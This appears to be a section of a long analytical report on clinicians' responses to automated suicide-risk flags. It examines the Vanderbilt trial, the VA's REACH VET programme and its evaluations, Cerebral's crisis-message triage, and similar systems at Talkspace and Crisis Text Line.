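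The researchers could have learned more by also showing the pop-up for a random sample of patients with low scores, which would have added a few extra questions about suicide. If clinicians had agreed to screen those patients as often as patients with high scores, they would probably have been responding to the pop-up itself rather than to anything they knew about the patient.

The trial can't show whether flags prevent suicide attempts either. Both groups received flags, and the researchers planned for as few as 75 patients in each because they were trying to detect a difference in clicks. Suppose a future trial compared flags with no flags, and the flags halved the rate of attempts from one in 225. By the usual formula, that trial would need about 21,000 visits by high-scoring patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and the three clinics would take almost 18 years to see that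 many.

Suicide attempts are more common among emergency patients, and the risk-score trial under way with them should finish collecting its main data in June 2027, according to AI Analytics' *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System*.

### How quickly alerts wear out

The pop-up worked by interrupting clinicians, and its effect might fade if the interruptions became routine. Research on other alerts gives only a rough idea of how fast. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates from 49% to 96%. They tested two explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation,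 in which they gradually stop responding to an alert as it becomes familiar.

The results fit the overload explanation better. Each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

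Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. However, they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

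Acceptance can fall for reasons other than fatigue, since a clinician with a good reason to override an alert will often have the same reason the next time it appears. Even among the heavy overriders whom Slight and colleagues studied, 68% of overrides were appropriate. Clinicians can reasonably learn to expect little from an alert that is nearly always wrong, but they may then miss the rare true alert because it looks like the others. A neurologist who saw one true flag in 225 and let that rate guide their response would hardly ever ask about suicide, even though asking might still be worthwhile.

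The Vanderbilt trial exposed clinicians to too few alerts to test any of this. The 596 flags amount to four to six per working day across all the clinics, and only about half were pop-ups, so the average clinician saw about four pop-ups in six months. A typical clinician in the New York study received that many reminders in one or two appointments. Repeat flags were also rare at Vanderbilt. The 596 flagged visits involved 561 patients, so no more than 35 flags (6%) were for someone already flagged during the trial, whereas over a quarter of the New York reminders were repeats.

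Walsh and colleagues report a single response rate for the whole six months. Comparing the first three months with the last three would leave only about 145 pop-ups in each half. If the response rate fell as fast as it did for the clinical trial alerts, it would be about five percentage points lower in the second half, a difference that could easily arise by chance with so few pop-ups.

The researchers originally planned a better test. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, they intended to extend the trial to other specialties for 18 months if the first phase met its goals. The entry now lists the study as completed, with only the 596 participants from neurology.

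A hospital that kept such an alert running might not notice if clinicians stopped responding to it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff said their organisation counts a pop-up as a success if it works as designed and gives accurate information, without considering acceptance rates or patient outcomes. The staff were reluctant to add pop-ups because there were already too many, but they seldom changed or retired the old ones.

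### What clinicians say about suicide flags

Mental health clinicians say their response to a flag would depend heavily on what triggered it. *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (2020) describes an online survey of 139 clinicians, only 68 of whom provided complete data. About 94% wanted to know which features had led to the flag, and 88% said knowing would influence treatment. They were more likely to change their decisions because of increased thoughts of suicide than because of the patient's age or physical health.

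This preference is a problem for a model like VSAIL, which uses age and physical diagnoses but has no direct information about a patient's current thoughts. A clinician who already knows that a patient is having more suicidal thoughts hardly needs the flag. The model is more useful when it flags someone because of a less obvious combination of facts, but clinicians say they would take these flags less seriously.

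The survey also asked what clinicians would do about a flag. The most common answer was a safety or crisis plan, but 21% said they would complete a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. Little evidence supports such contracts, so a clinician could believe a correct flag and still respond badly. These answers are only stated intentions from a small group who chose to finish a survey on the subject.

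*Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) reports a more in-depth study of 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, 24 of them from psychiatry. In ten focus groups in early 2020, the researchers showed participants a prototype with a risk score and the main factors behind it. Most reactions were positive, and clinicians particularly liked the idea of finding patients whom ordinary screening would miss. However, the researchers had invited some participants because of their interest in suicide prevention, so the average doctor may be less enthusiastic.

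Participants in seven of the ten groups worried about alert fatigue or about becoming desensitised to suicide alerts. More than half of the 40 participants said they already received too many automated alerts. Yet clinicians in seven groups wanted the system to push risk information to them, while those in only two preferred to look it up. The Vanderbilt results lend some support to the majority's preference, because clinicians rarely acted on a flag they had to open themselves.

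Liability was the most common concern and came up in every group. Many clinicians feared that a court would hold them responsible if they decided not to admit a flagged patient who then attempted suicide. Walsh encountered similar worries when launching the neurology trial. In his abstract in the *Proceedings of the 15th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2023), he listed liability and the documentation needed to prevent litigation among the barriers, and reported that clinicians' comfort with suicide prevention varied widely.

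Fear of liability might make clinicians follow flags too readily and send patients to hospital unnecessarily. It might also encourage them to click whichever option looks most responsible. At Vanderbilt, that was "agree to screen" rather than "disagree", and clinicians there, unlike those in the US veterans' programme, had no duty to follow up a flag. But if a patient later came to harm, a record of agreeing to screen with no assessment afterwards could be harder to defend than an honest disagreement with the alert.

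## The US veterans' programme that flags the highest-risk patients

The US Veterans Health Administration, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), gives its clinicians less choice than Vanderbilt's neurologists had. When its model flags a patient, a clinician must review that patient's care and try to contact them. The programme has run nationally since 2017 and is called REACH VET, short for Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment.

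### From a monthly score to a phone call

The first version of the model, which VA used until June 2025, was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. VA researchers started with 381 variables and then found 61 that predicted suicide about as well. These include earlier suicide attempts, psychiatric diagnoses, certain prescriptions and recent emergency visits. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, sets out the monthly routine:

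1. Software scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and lists the top 0.1% at each facility.
2. A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard and notifies a suitable clinician, usually the one who works most closely with the patient.
3. The clinician re-evaluates the patient's care, considers changes such as a safety plan or closer monitoring, and tries to contact the patient, all within two weeks.
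4. The coordinator and the clinician each document what they did.

Clinicians have no script for talking to a flagged veteran. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, explains that the clinician tells the veteran about the raised risk, offers help and asks what the veteran thinks. VA recommends particular measures but doesn't require any, because there is little evidence about what helps people flagged by a statistical model.

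The list has about 6,500 names a month, or roughly 45 per facility. It works as a quota, whereas Vanderbilt used a fixed threshold. A facility with unusually healthy patients still has to list its top 0.1%, and a patient can drop off the list because other people's scores went up.

Many veterans appear on the list month after month. In the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a VA official testified that the programme had identified over 130,000 veterans since 2017. At 6,500 names a month, the average flagged veteran had been on the list about five times. Clinicians may sensibly decide that a veteran who has been flagged before needs no further outreach, but repeats also made New York doctors less likely to accept reminders.

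### Why 98% completion is not calibrated reliance

VA tracked whether staff had recorded each step. Completion rose steeply over three and a half years:

| Recorded step | April 2017 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator accepted the name and assigned a clinician | 90% | 100% |
| Clinician accepted the task | 58% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 54% | 98% |
| Clinician attempted outreach | 50% | 98% |

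In the first month, some facilities attempted no outreach, but by the last month the lowest rate at any facility was 81%. Managers contributed a lot to this improvement. Regional leaders received the figures every month, and national staff offered help to facilities that fell behind. Landes (2024) evaluated outside support at 23 facilities that had missed their targets and found that it raised the odds of an outreach attempt. The other measures also improved over time, but the support made no clear difference to them.

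A response rate of 98% leaves almost no room for clinicians to treat right and wrong flags differently. If they respond to 98% of each, their d′ is zero and their bias is about −2, which means they follow nearly every flag without distinguishing the right ones from the wrong ones. A clinician who was alarmed by a flag and one who thought it was nonsense would leave the same entries in the record, because VA had already decided how both should respond.

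Compulsory review may well be a good decision. It prevents the most basic kind of under-reliance, in which nobody looks at the flag, and it matters most for patients nobody was worried about. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the model identified some of these patients, veterans whom other methods had missed. After the review, the clinician still has to judge whether anything about the patient's care should change, and the four measures don't cover that.

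*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) looked at flagged patients who had gone two years without a suicide safety plan. Only 16.8% got a new one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar patients before the programme began. Perhaps clinicians judged that the others didn't need a plan, or patients refused, or the review was a formality.

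Outreach counts as attempted even if nobody answers. In December 2018, clinicians tried to contact 5,665 of 6,624 flagged veterans and reached 4,020, or 61% of everyone on the list. By September 2021, they were trying to contact 99% of flagged veterans and reached 89% of those. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) notes that the help is voluntary, so veterans can decline it. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with people who didn't respond.

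### What the evaluations compared

VA introduced the programme everywhere at once, so there was no randomised control group. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because people tend to reach the top of the list after a very bad spell, and many would improve without the programme. To address this, McCarthy and colleagues used a triple-difference analysis of records from 173,313 people.

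They first compared each patient's six months after being listed with the six months before. They then subtracted the change among patients just below the line, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%, who got no flag. Finally, they ran the same model over records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted the gap between the equivalent groups at that time. For completed outpatient appointments, the average changes per patient were:

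| | Top 0.1% | Just below the line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | +4.38 | +2.36 | 2.02 |
| During the programme | +3.94 | +1.53 | 2.41 |

The gap grew by 0.39 appointments, or 0.31 after adjustment for age and sex, and McCarthy and colleagues attribute this growth to the programme.

In the table, flagged patients' appointments rose by less during the programme than similar patients' appointments had before it. The programme's estimated effect is positive only because the increase shrank even more among patients just below the cutoff for flagging. If appointments were getting scarcer for everybody, the programme may have protected flagged patients from the shortage. But if clinicians made time for flagged patients by seeing the next-riskiest patients less often, the method would wrongly count those patients' lost appointments as a benefit of the programme.

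Inpatient mental health admissions fell by 0.08 per person and days with an emergency visit by 0.03, both small changes. The number of outpatient mental health visits didn't clearly change. The best-known result is a 5% reduction in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt. On this measure, the flagged patients themselves improved more than similar patients had before the programme. The share with a recorded attempt fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 7 before. Among patients just below the cut-off for flagging, it fell by 4 points, compared with 3 before.

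The size of this effect is uncertain, however. The unadjusted estimate was 2 percentage points, and adjusting for age and sex raised it to 5, a surprisingly big change given how little the groups differed in either. Trends in attempts also differed slightly between the groups before anyone was flagged. On the other hand, staff who watch flagged patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

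The evaluation found no effect on deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of similar patients before the programme. Detecting a 10% reduction would have required about 430,000 people, roughly three times the number with cause-of-death data.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and included patients flagged up to June 2021. They compared suicide rates among flagged patients and patients just below the threshold for flagging, to see whether the programme had narrowed the gap. Over 12 months, the flagged patients' rate was 1.34 times as high before the programme and 1.68 times as high during it. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.25, and a ratio below 1 would favour the programme. The 95% confidence interval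 runs from 0.94 to 1.67, so the apparent increase could easily be due to chance.

Over 24 months the result was 0.92, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.24, which is consistent with anything from a third fewer deaths to a quarter more. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference in suicides over a year would have required about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that the programme may do less for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt.

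David Shulkin, who led VA when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had shown it was "saving veterans lives", but neither evaluation found that. He also recalled veterans asking how the caller knew this was the worst time of their life. The programme makes thousands of calls a month, mostly to people who are very unwell, so some will come at a terrible moment even if the model's timing is poor.

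### One death in 1,850 flags

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the first model to all VA patients at the start of each of five months in 2018 and counted suicides over the next 30 days. In an average month, 179 of about 6.3 million patients died by suicide. The model had flagged 6,276 patients, of whom an average of 3.4 died by suicide. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.054%, or about one in 1,850, and 98.1% of the suicides were among patients it had not flagged.

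VA's descriptions of the programme sound very different. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*, for example, puts the suicide rate among flagged veterans at 30 to 60 times the usual rate. Both kinds of figure can be right because about one VA patient in 35,000 dies by suicide in a given 30 days, and even a risk many times higher than that is still small.

The time window explains much of the remaining difference. The "30 times" figure comes from VA's test of the original model, in which the 0.1% of patients it ranked at highest risk died by suicide at an annual rate of 1,079 per 100,000, compared with 36 for patients overall.

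| Window | Flagged patients who died by suicide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.054% (1 in 1,850) | Harris and colleagues, 2018 |
| 6 months | 0.28% (1 in 360) | McCarthy and colleagues, flagged 2017–18 |
| 1 year | 1.08% (1 in 93) | Annual rate in the test of the original model |

The different time windows explain only part of the gap, because one-twelfth of the annual figure would be 0.09%, not 0.054%. Harris and colleagues found that flagged patients died at 19 times the rate of other patients, not 30 times. But with only three or four deaths a month, their confidence interval runs from 12 to 31, so the model may not have got worse. Care that prevented some deaths could also have lowered the figure, although Harris and colleagues think the effect was minimal because the 2021 evaluation found no fall in deaths.

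A low PPV was unavoidable, because even a perfect model that put all 179 people who died on a list of 6,276 would have had a PPV of just under 3%. The actual model's more serious weakness is that it flagged only three or four of those 179 people.

The model does much better at finding people who go on to attempt suicide. About 5.2% of flagged patients attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, and the flagged group contained 14.5% of all patients who did. The flagged group had about 95 attempts for every death, compared with 11 or 12 among VA patients generally. VA trained the model to predict deaths, but most of the outcomes it catches are recorded, non-fatal attempts. Closer monitoring of flagged patients may explain part of this.

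The case for a compulsory response depends heavily on those attempts. If each review and phone call takes half an hour, clinicians would spend about 920 hours for every flagged patient who was going to die by suicide within 30 days, but only about 10 hours for every one who was going to attempt or die by suicide. Ten hours seems well worth it if the call helps.

Adding what clinicians know to the model doesn't easily improve it. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, tried this for veterans involved with the courts or prisons, who have a very high suicide rate. They added four predictors that clinicians had identified, including family discord, severe pain and a positive result on the Columbia scale. The PPV for attempts or deaths was 12.1% with these additions and 12.4% without them. The clinicians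 may still have been right about what matters, because a diagnosis code for family discord contains much less information than a clinician has from knowing the family.

### What a missing flag tells a clinician

Each month, roughly 175 VA patients who were not on the programme's high-risk list died by suicide within 30 days of its creation. Each death may have involved an error of omission.

Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, studied 4,584 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018. For 2,842 of them (62%), someone had written a note in the health record between 5 and 30 days before the death. Some of these notes may have been purely administrative, but others probably came from appointments where someone could have asked about suicide. Only 13.7% of the 2,842 had risk scores in the top 1%, a group ten times as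 large as the one VA flags.

The threshold for flagging patients is also fairly arbitrary. In the years before the programme, 0.25% of patients above it died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.18% of those just below. A clinician who treated the two groups very differently would be relying too heavily on the flag.

Flagging more people would soon make VA's list unmanageable. The developers estimate that the top 5% of patients account for 24% of suicides, but flagging all of them would mean a list of about 314,000 people, or more than 2,000 per facility every month. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped cut the model to 61 variables, would prefer to use a separate model for recently hospitalised patients instead. He told Government Executive that it would find three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same effort.

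VA says unflagged patients have other protection. One of its AI officials, Evan Carey, told Congress that veterans' care "does not depend only on" a flag, as Government Executive (2025) reported. Meerwijk and colleagues also note that suicidal patients outside the top 0.1% get care under VA's clinical guideline. These statements describe what should happen, but nobody seems to have measured whether clinicians ask unflagged patients about suicide less often than they did before the programme.

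The evidence from patients just below the cutoff for being flagged is tentative and mixed. Their outpatient appointments increased by less during the programme than before it, which is consistent with clinicians feeling reassured or having less time. But among those without a recent safety plan, the share who got a new one rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.6%, which suggests otherwise.

VA could test this properly with data it already has. Patients just above and just below the flagging threshold have similar risks, so a sharp difference in how often clinicians asked them about suicide would show the flag's effect. Comparing patients below the threshold with patients who had the same scores before 2017 would then help show whether the flag only drew attention to some patients or also took it away from others.

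Clinicians are unlikely to discover the problem themselves. At the 2018 rate, an average facility would have one suicide within 30 days of a flag about every three and a half years. Its staff might not learn of that suicide, because facilities' own reports capture only about a third of suicides among VA patients, according to McCarthy.

### Criticism over women, and REACH VET 2.0

The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom the Fuller Project, found that the first model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among female veterans. About one in three women in VA care report military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men. Miller replied that VA had considered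 sexual trauma but it was not among the strongest predictors. Later that year, Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill requiring VA to add both factors, according to Army Times' *Senator seeks to overhaul VA suicide prevention algorithm favoring men* (2024).

Miller and his critics could both be right. About 93% of flagged patients were men, so a variable that matters mainly for women can barely improve a model's overall score, even if it makes predictions for women much more accurate.

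Dimambro and colleagues compared people who died by suicide with living patients who had the same risk score. Women made up 4.2% of those who died and 7.7% of the living patients. At a given score, women were less likely than men to die by suicide, so the model doesn't seem to have scored women too low compared with men. It may still have been bad at identifying which women were in danger. Recorded sexual trauma was also less common among those who died (4.4% against 6.2%), but these figures combine men and women, so they can't show how well trauma predicts suicide among women.

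VA switched to a new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on the records of more than 7 million veterans. It reports that the model identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that REACH VET 2.0 includes sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The 2018 accuracy figures don't apply to the new model. But it still flags the top 0.1% of patients, so unless the number of suicides has changed a lot, its PPV for death within 30 days can't exceed about 3% either.

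The change of model also affects what counts as calibrated reliance. A clinician who knew that the first model left out sexual trauma had good reason to raise their estimate of risk for an unflagged woman with that history. Making the same adjustment to the new score would count the trauma twice, because the score already includes it, but the clinician may not know that the model has changed.

The programme has solid political support. The funding law for fiscal 2026 encourages VA to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide, and Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) lists REACH VET as still in use. In September 2026, KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reported that suicide rates had fallen among veterans enrolled in VA health care and risen among those who weren't.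 The flags probably explain little of that fall, because at the first model's accuracy, preventing every suicide within 30 days of a flag would have lowered the total among VA patients by only about 2%.

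## Triage of patients' chat messages at Cerebral

Crisis specialists at the telehealth company Cerebral can check a flag by reading the message that comes with it, which VA clinicians can't do. This should make it easier for the specialists to tell good flags from bad ones, and for researchers to find out whether they do. The flags come from software called Crisis Message Detector 1, which Cerebral had running by October 2022. Swaminathan and colleagues published the results in November 2023. Language models have since overtaken the software's methods, but published figures from live use are available for few newer systems, and those systems share some of its problems.

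### From a patient's message to a specialist's click

Cerebral's patients can write to their care team about anything from a missed appointment to suicidal thoughts, and fewer than one message in 100 concerns a crisis. Every ten minutes, the software collects the new messages and works through them:

1. A filter looks for any of 275 words and phrases that are common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" or "feel terrible". Messages without a match go no further.
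2. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as VA's first model, gives each remaining message a probability of being a crisis. It uses phrases of one to five words, and gives more weight to those that are frequent in the message but rare in other messages.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the software posts the message to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, with a link to the patient's record.
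4. A crisis specialist reads the post and clicks "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged". A database stores the answer, which Cerebral can use to retrain the model.

A crisis can be anything from domestic violence to suicidal thoughts, and ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also count. A correct flag therefore doesn't necessarily mean the patient was in danger, and the system's PPV can't be compared with the one-in-1,850 figure for the VA, which is based on deaths.

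### Where the threshold came from

Swaminathan and colleagues asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many harmless messages they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing their answers, the group settled on 20, which means they considered a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

This ratio implies a threshold. Suppose that a message has probability p of being a crisis, and that a false alarm costs 1 unit. The expected costs are:

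cost of flagging = (1 − p) × 1

cost of not flagging = p × 20

Flagging is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1/21, or about 0.048. The specialists should therefore see any message with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a crisis.

In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan argues that a model's users, not its builders, should choose its threshold. This seems right, since the specialists have to read the false alarms. But the calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally bad. If a long run of them made the specialists less attentive, the later ones would be worse than the first.

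Swaminathan and colleagues report a threshold of 0.01 rather than 0.048, which would make sense if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This isn't necessarily a mistake. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms on messages they had already labelled. That threshold equals 0.048 only if the model is well calibrated, which it wasn't on the first test.

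However, a threshold of 0.01 seems inconsistent with the results from live use. In October 2022, the median score for harmless messages was 0.019, so a threshold of 0.01 would have flagged more than half of those the model scored, but the model flagged about 3% of them. A quarter of the harmless messages scored above 0.069, so either the threshold in use was higher than that or one of the published figures is wrong.

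### The results from October 2022

During that month, 32,803 patients sent 102,471 messages. The table shows what happened to these messages, as reconstructed from the published percentages, so the numbers of false alarms are approximate.

| | Counted as a crisis | Counted as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 516 | 270 | 786 |
| Scored by the model but not flagged | 13 | 8,996 | 9,009 |
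| Stopped by the filter | 4 | 92,672 | 92,676 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) was 66%, and the reported sensitivity was 97.5%. Daily PPV ranged from 48% to 85%, but with about 25 flags a day, chance alone would produce a spread about that wide.

Flagging every message that passed the filter would have caught the 13 crises the model missed, but it would also have raised about 9,000 more false alarms, or nearly 700 for each additional crisis. That is far too many by the group's own ratio, provided that 13 is the true number of misses.

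Before it used the software, Cerebral took over nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. In October, the median time from a patient sending a flagged message to a specialist clicking on it was about ten minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the software to post the message, and specialists usually clicked within a minute after that.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because nine hours is the mean for all chat messages and ten minutes is the median for flagged ones. If nine messages get a response in ten minutes and one waits 90 hours over a long weekend, the mean is about nine hours and the median is ten minutes. Staff may also have answered obvious crises sooner than questions about appointments. The software probably saved a lot of time, but these figures don't show how much.

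The measured time also ended when the specialist clicked, not when someone reached the patient. It excluded crises that the model missed, which Cerebral's support staff still had to pass on to the specialists.

### Why the PPV had been 35%

On an earlier test set of 481 messages, the model flagged roughly 440, and only 35% of those were crises (the PPV). About 33% of all the messages in the set were crises, so the model did hardly better than picking messages at random.

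In October, crises made up only about 5% of the messages that passed the filter. A lower base rate normally lowers the PPV, but the PPV nearly doubled. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to how they built the earlier set. They first labelled 596 random messages that had passed the filter and found only 17 crises. To find more, they labelled 606 messages that patients had sent in the week before a crisis recorded in Cerebral's log, and 365 of these were crises.

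The harmless messages in the second group were hard to classify because they came from people who were about to enter a crisis. One patient wrote "I want nothing" and mentioned sensing a danger. A typical harmless message in October was more like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone". The model's specificity was 12% on the earlier set and 97% in October.

This explanation is plausible, but Swaminathan and colleagues' check of it gave an odd result. They discarded harmless October messages at random until crises were as common as in the earlier set, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, almost exactly the AUC on the earlier set. The AUC depends on how crisis messages rank against harmless ones, not on how many there are of each, so discarding harmless messages at random should leave it about the same. It would fall if they had discarded only messages that the model had correctly left unflagged,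 keeping all the false alarms.

The easier messages probably account for much of the improvement. A higher threshold and the change in labelling may also have contributed. Three trained labellers had judged the earlier messages, and crisis specialists had settled the doubtful cases. In October, specialists labelled the flagged messages while responding to the flags.

### When the specialist's click is the right answer

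Specialists knew that the software had flagged every message in the Slack channel. They used buttons to mark whether a flag was appropriate. Their answers were treated as the correct labels for the messages, so the data can't show whether they relied on the flags too much or too little.

If only 450 of the 786 flagged messages were really crises, and the specialists accepted another 66 because the software had flagged them, they would have followed about 20% of the wrong flags. The true PPV would be 57%, but the database would still show 516 accepted flags and a PPV of 66%. Automation bias would make the model look more accurate than it was, and no one could detect this from the database.

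Crises that specialists wrongly dismissed would be just as hard to see, because the record would show them as false alarms by the model. Swaminathan and colleagues reviewed the misses that staff reported but not the false alarms. If the specialists were wrong about one dismissal in 20, they dismissed about 13 real crises, as many as the model missed among the messages it scored.

The specialists dismissed about a third of the flags, so they weren't approving everything. A minute is long enough to read a message, since those that passed the filter had a median length of 170 characters. It is probably too short to search the patient's record for anything that would change the message's meaning.

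The specialists may have accepted flags too readily. When the trained labellers read random messages that had passed the filter, they judged 2.8% to be crises. In October the figure was 5.4%, even though it excluded any crises that nobody noticed. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it has other possible causes. Cerebral's patients had changed, the team had updated the filter, and the labellers' sample left out duplicate messages.

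*A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* warns that a model's risk label can shape how a clinician understands a client and what she writes in the record. If Cerebral retrained its software on the specialists' clicks, the new version would learn from any wrong flags they had accepted and would be more likely to repeat them.

Counsellors' risk labels can be unreliable even when no software prediction has influenced them. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service based in Utah. Its counsellors, who were qualified or nearly qualified social workers, had rated each client's risk after the conversation without seeing any prediction. A team of four then re-read 65 conversations in which the model and the counsellor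 disagreed.

The team re-read the 32 conversations that the model had apparently missed and judged 15 to be lower risk. The published figures for the 33 apparent false alarms conflict, but the team judged either 13 or about 20 of them to be higher risk. This suggests that the model was right in a large share of its apparent errors. However, the team re-read only the conversations where the model and the counsellor disagreed. That could raise the model's score but not lower it, because mistakes that the model and the counsellor had both made still counted as correct answers.

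### The messages nobody flagged

The software left about 101,700 messages unflagged in October, and Swaminathan and colleagues counted each as harmless unless somebody reported it. They learned of 17 crisis messages that the software had missed. They expected to hear about nearly all such misses, because support staff read patients' messages as part of their normal work and company policy requires them to pass every crisis to the specialists.

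Staff can only report a crisis that they notice. If they had started to rely on the software and read unflagged messages less carefully, they would have made more errors of omission. They would also have reported fewer of the model's misses, so its measured sensitivity would have gone up.

A small number of unnoticed crises would change the result. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages was a crisis that nobody reported, the system missed about 100 more crises, and its true sensitivity was about 81%.

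Four of the 17 reported misses never reached the model, because the patients used phrases that weren't in the filter, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The team could add only the phrases that someone had brought to its attention. This also weakens a separate analysis of patients aged 18 to 21, which the researchers ran partly because young people may use different slang. Sensitivity in this group was 98%, based on about 40 crises, but slang that neither the filter nor the staff recognised would not have counted as a miss.

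Even the number of reported misses is uncertain. The analysis of the model's failures lists four crisis messages that the filter stopped, but the table describing the messages lists 28. Four misses would fit the filter's reported sensitivity of 99.3%, while 28 would lower it to 95%.

The headline sensitivity of 97.5% appears to cover only the 529 crises that passed the filter, of which 516 were detected. The crises the filter missed should count too, because it makes no difference to a patient which part of the software missed her message. With those included, the sensitivity of the whole system was 96.8% if the filter missed four crises and 92.6% if it missed 28.

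Re-reading some of the unflagged material can reveal misses that nobody reported. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues did this in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them worked. A safety classifier screens users' messages to Ash and shows them crisis resources if it detects a risk of suicide or self-injury. The researchers took 20,000 random conversations and had a language model read each one four times.

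The language model flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already flagged. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. But the classifier had missed at least 80 cases, and probably more, because the clinicians never saw conversations that neither system had flagged.

This rate doesn't apply to Cerebral because a conversation with a chatbot is much longer than a message to a care team. Ash's alerts also go to users, so the audit doesn't cover how clinicians respond to them.

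### Talkspace's alerts and Crisis Text Line's queue

Talkspace, another online therapy company, sends its alerts to the patient's own therapist instead of a central team. Talkspace (2023) announced that its software had flagged about 32,000 members since 2019, and its undated page *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* describes the alerts as still in use. The therapist knows the patient and would normally read the message anyway, so the alert mainly affects how soon she reads it.

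Talkspace describes the model as 83% accurate. That figure seems to come from *Just in time crisis response*, by Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues, which reports an AUC of 82.78 out of 100. AUC measures how well the model ranks sentences by risk, not the share of alerts that are correct. That share could easily be below half if risky sentences are rare.

The model's training data may also underrepresent warning signs that therapists missed. To find examples of patients expressing suicidal thoughts, Bantilan and colleagues searched transcripts for signs that a therapist had stepped in to prevent suicide. Expert raters then judged how much risk the patients had expressed. This is an efficient way to find rare cases, and the raters weren't reacting to an alert. But the search was less likely to find hints that a therapist had overlooked.

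The company has published very little about what therapists do with the alerts. In an internal survey, 83% of its providers found them useful, but the antidepressant prescribers in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment also gave fairly high ratings to advice that didn't help them. Talkspace also reports that more than half of the flagged members who stayed in care improved, but without a comparison group, this can't show that the alerts helped.

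Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, uses flags to decide who gets help first. When the service launched in 2013, its software searched opening messages for 50 words such as "die" and "cut". Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that a match highlighted the texter in orange and moved them to the top of the queue. The software flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

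The charity replaced the list with a model trained on past conversations, which cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later neural-network version that identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk. The undated first issue of *Interconnected* describes AI triage as part of the current service.

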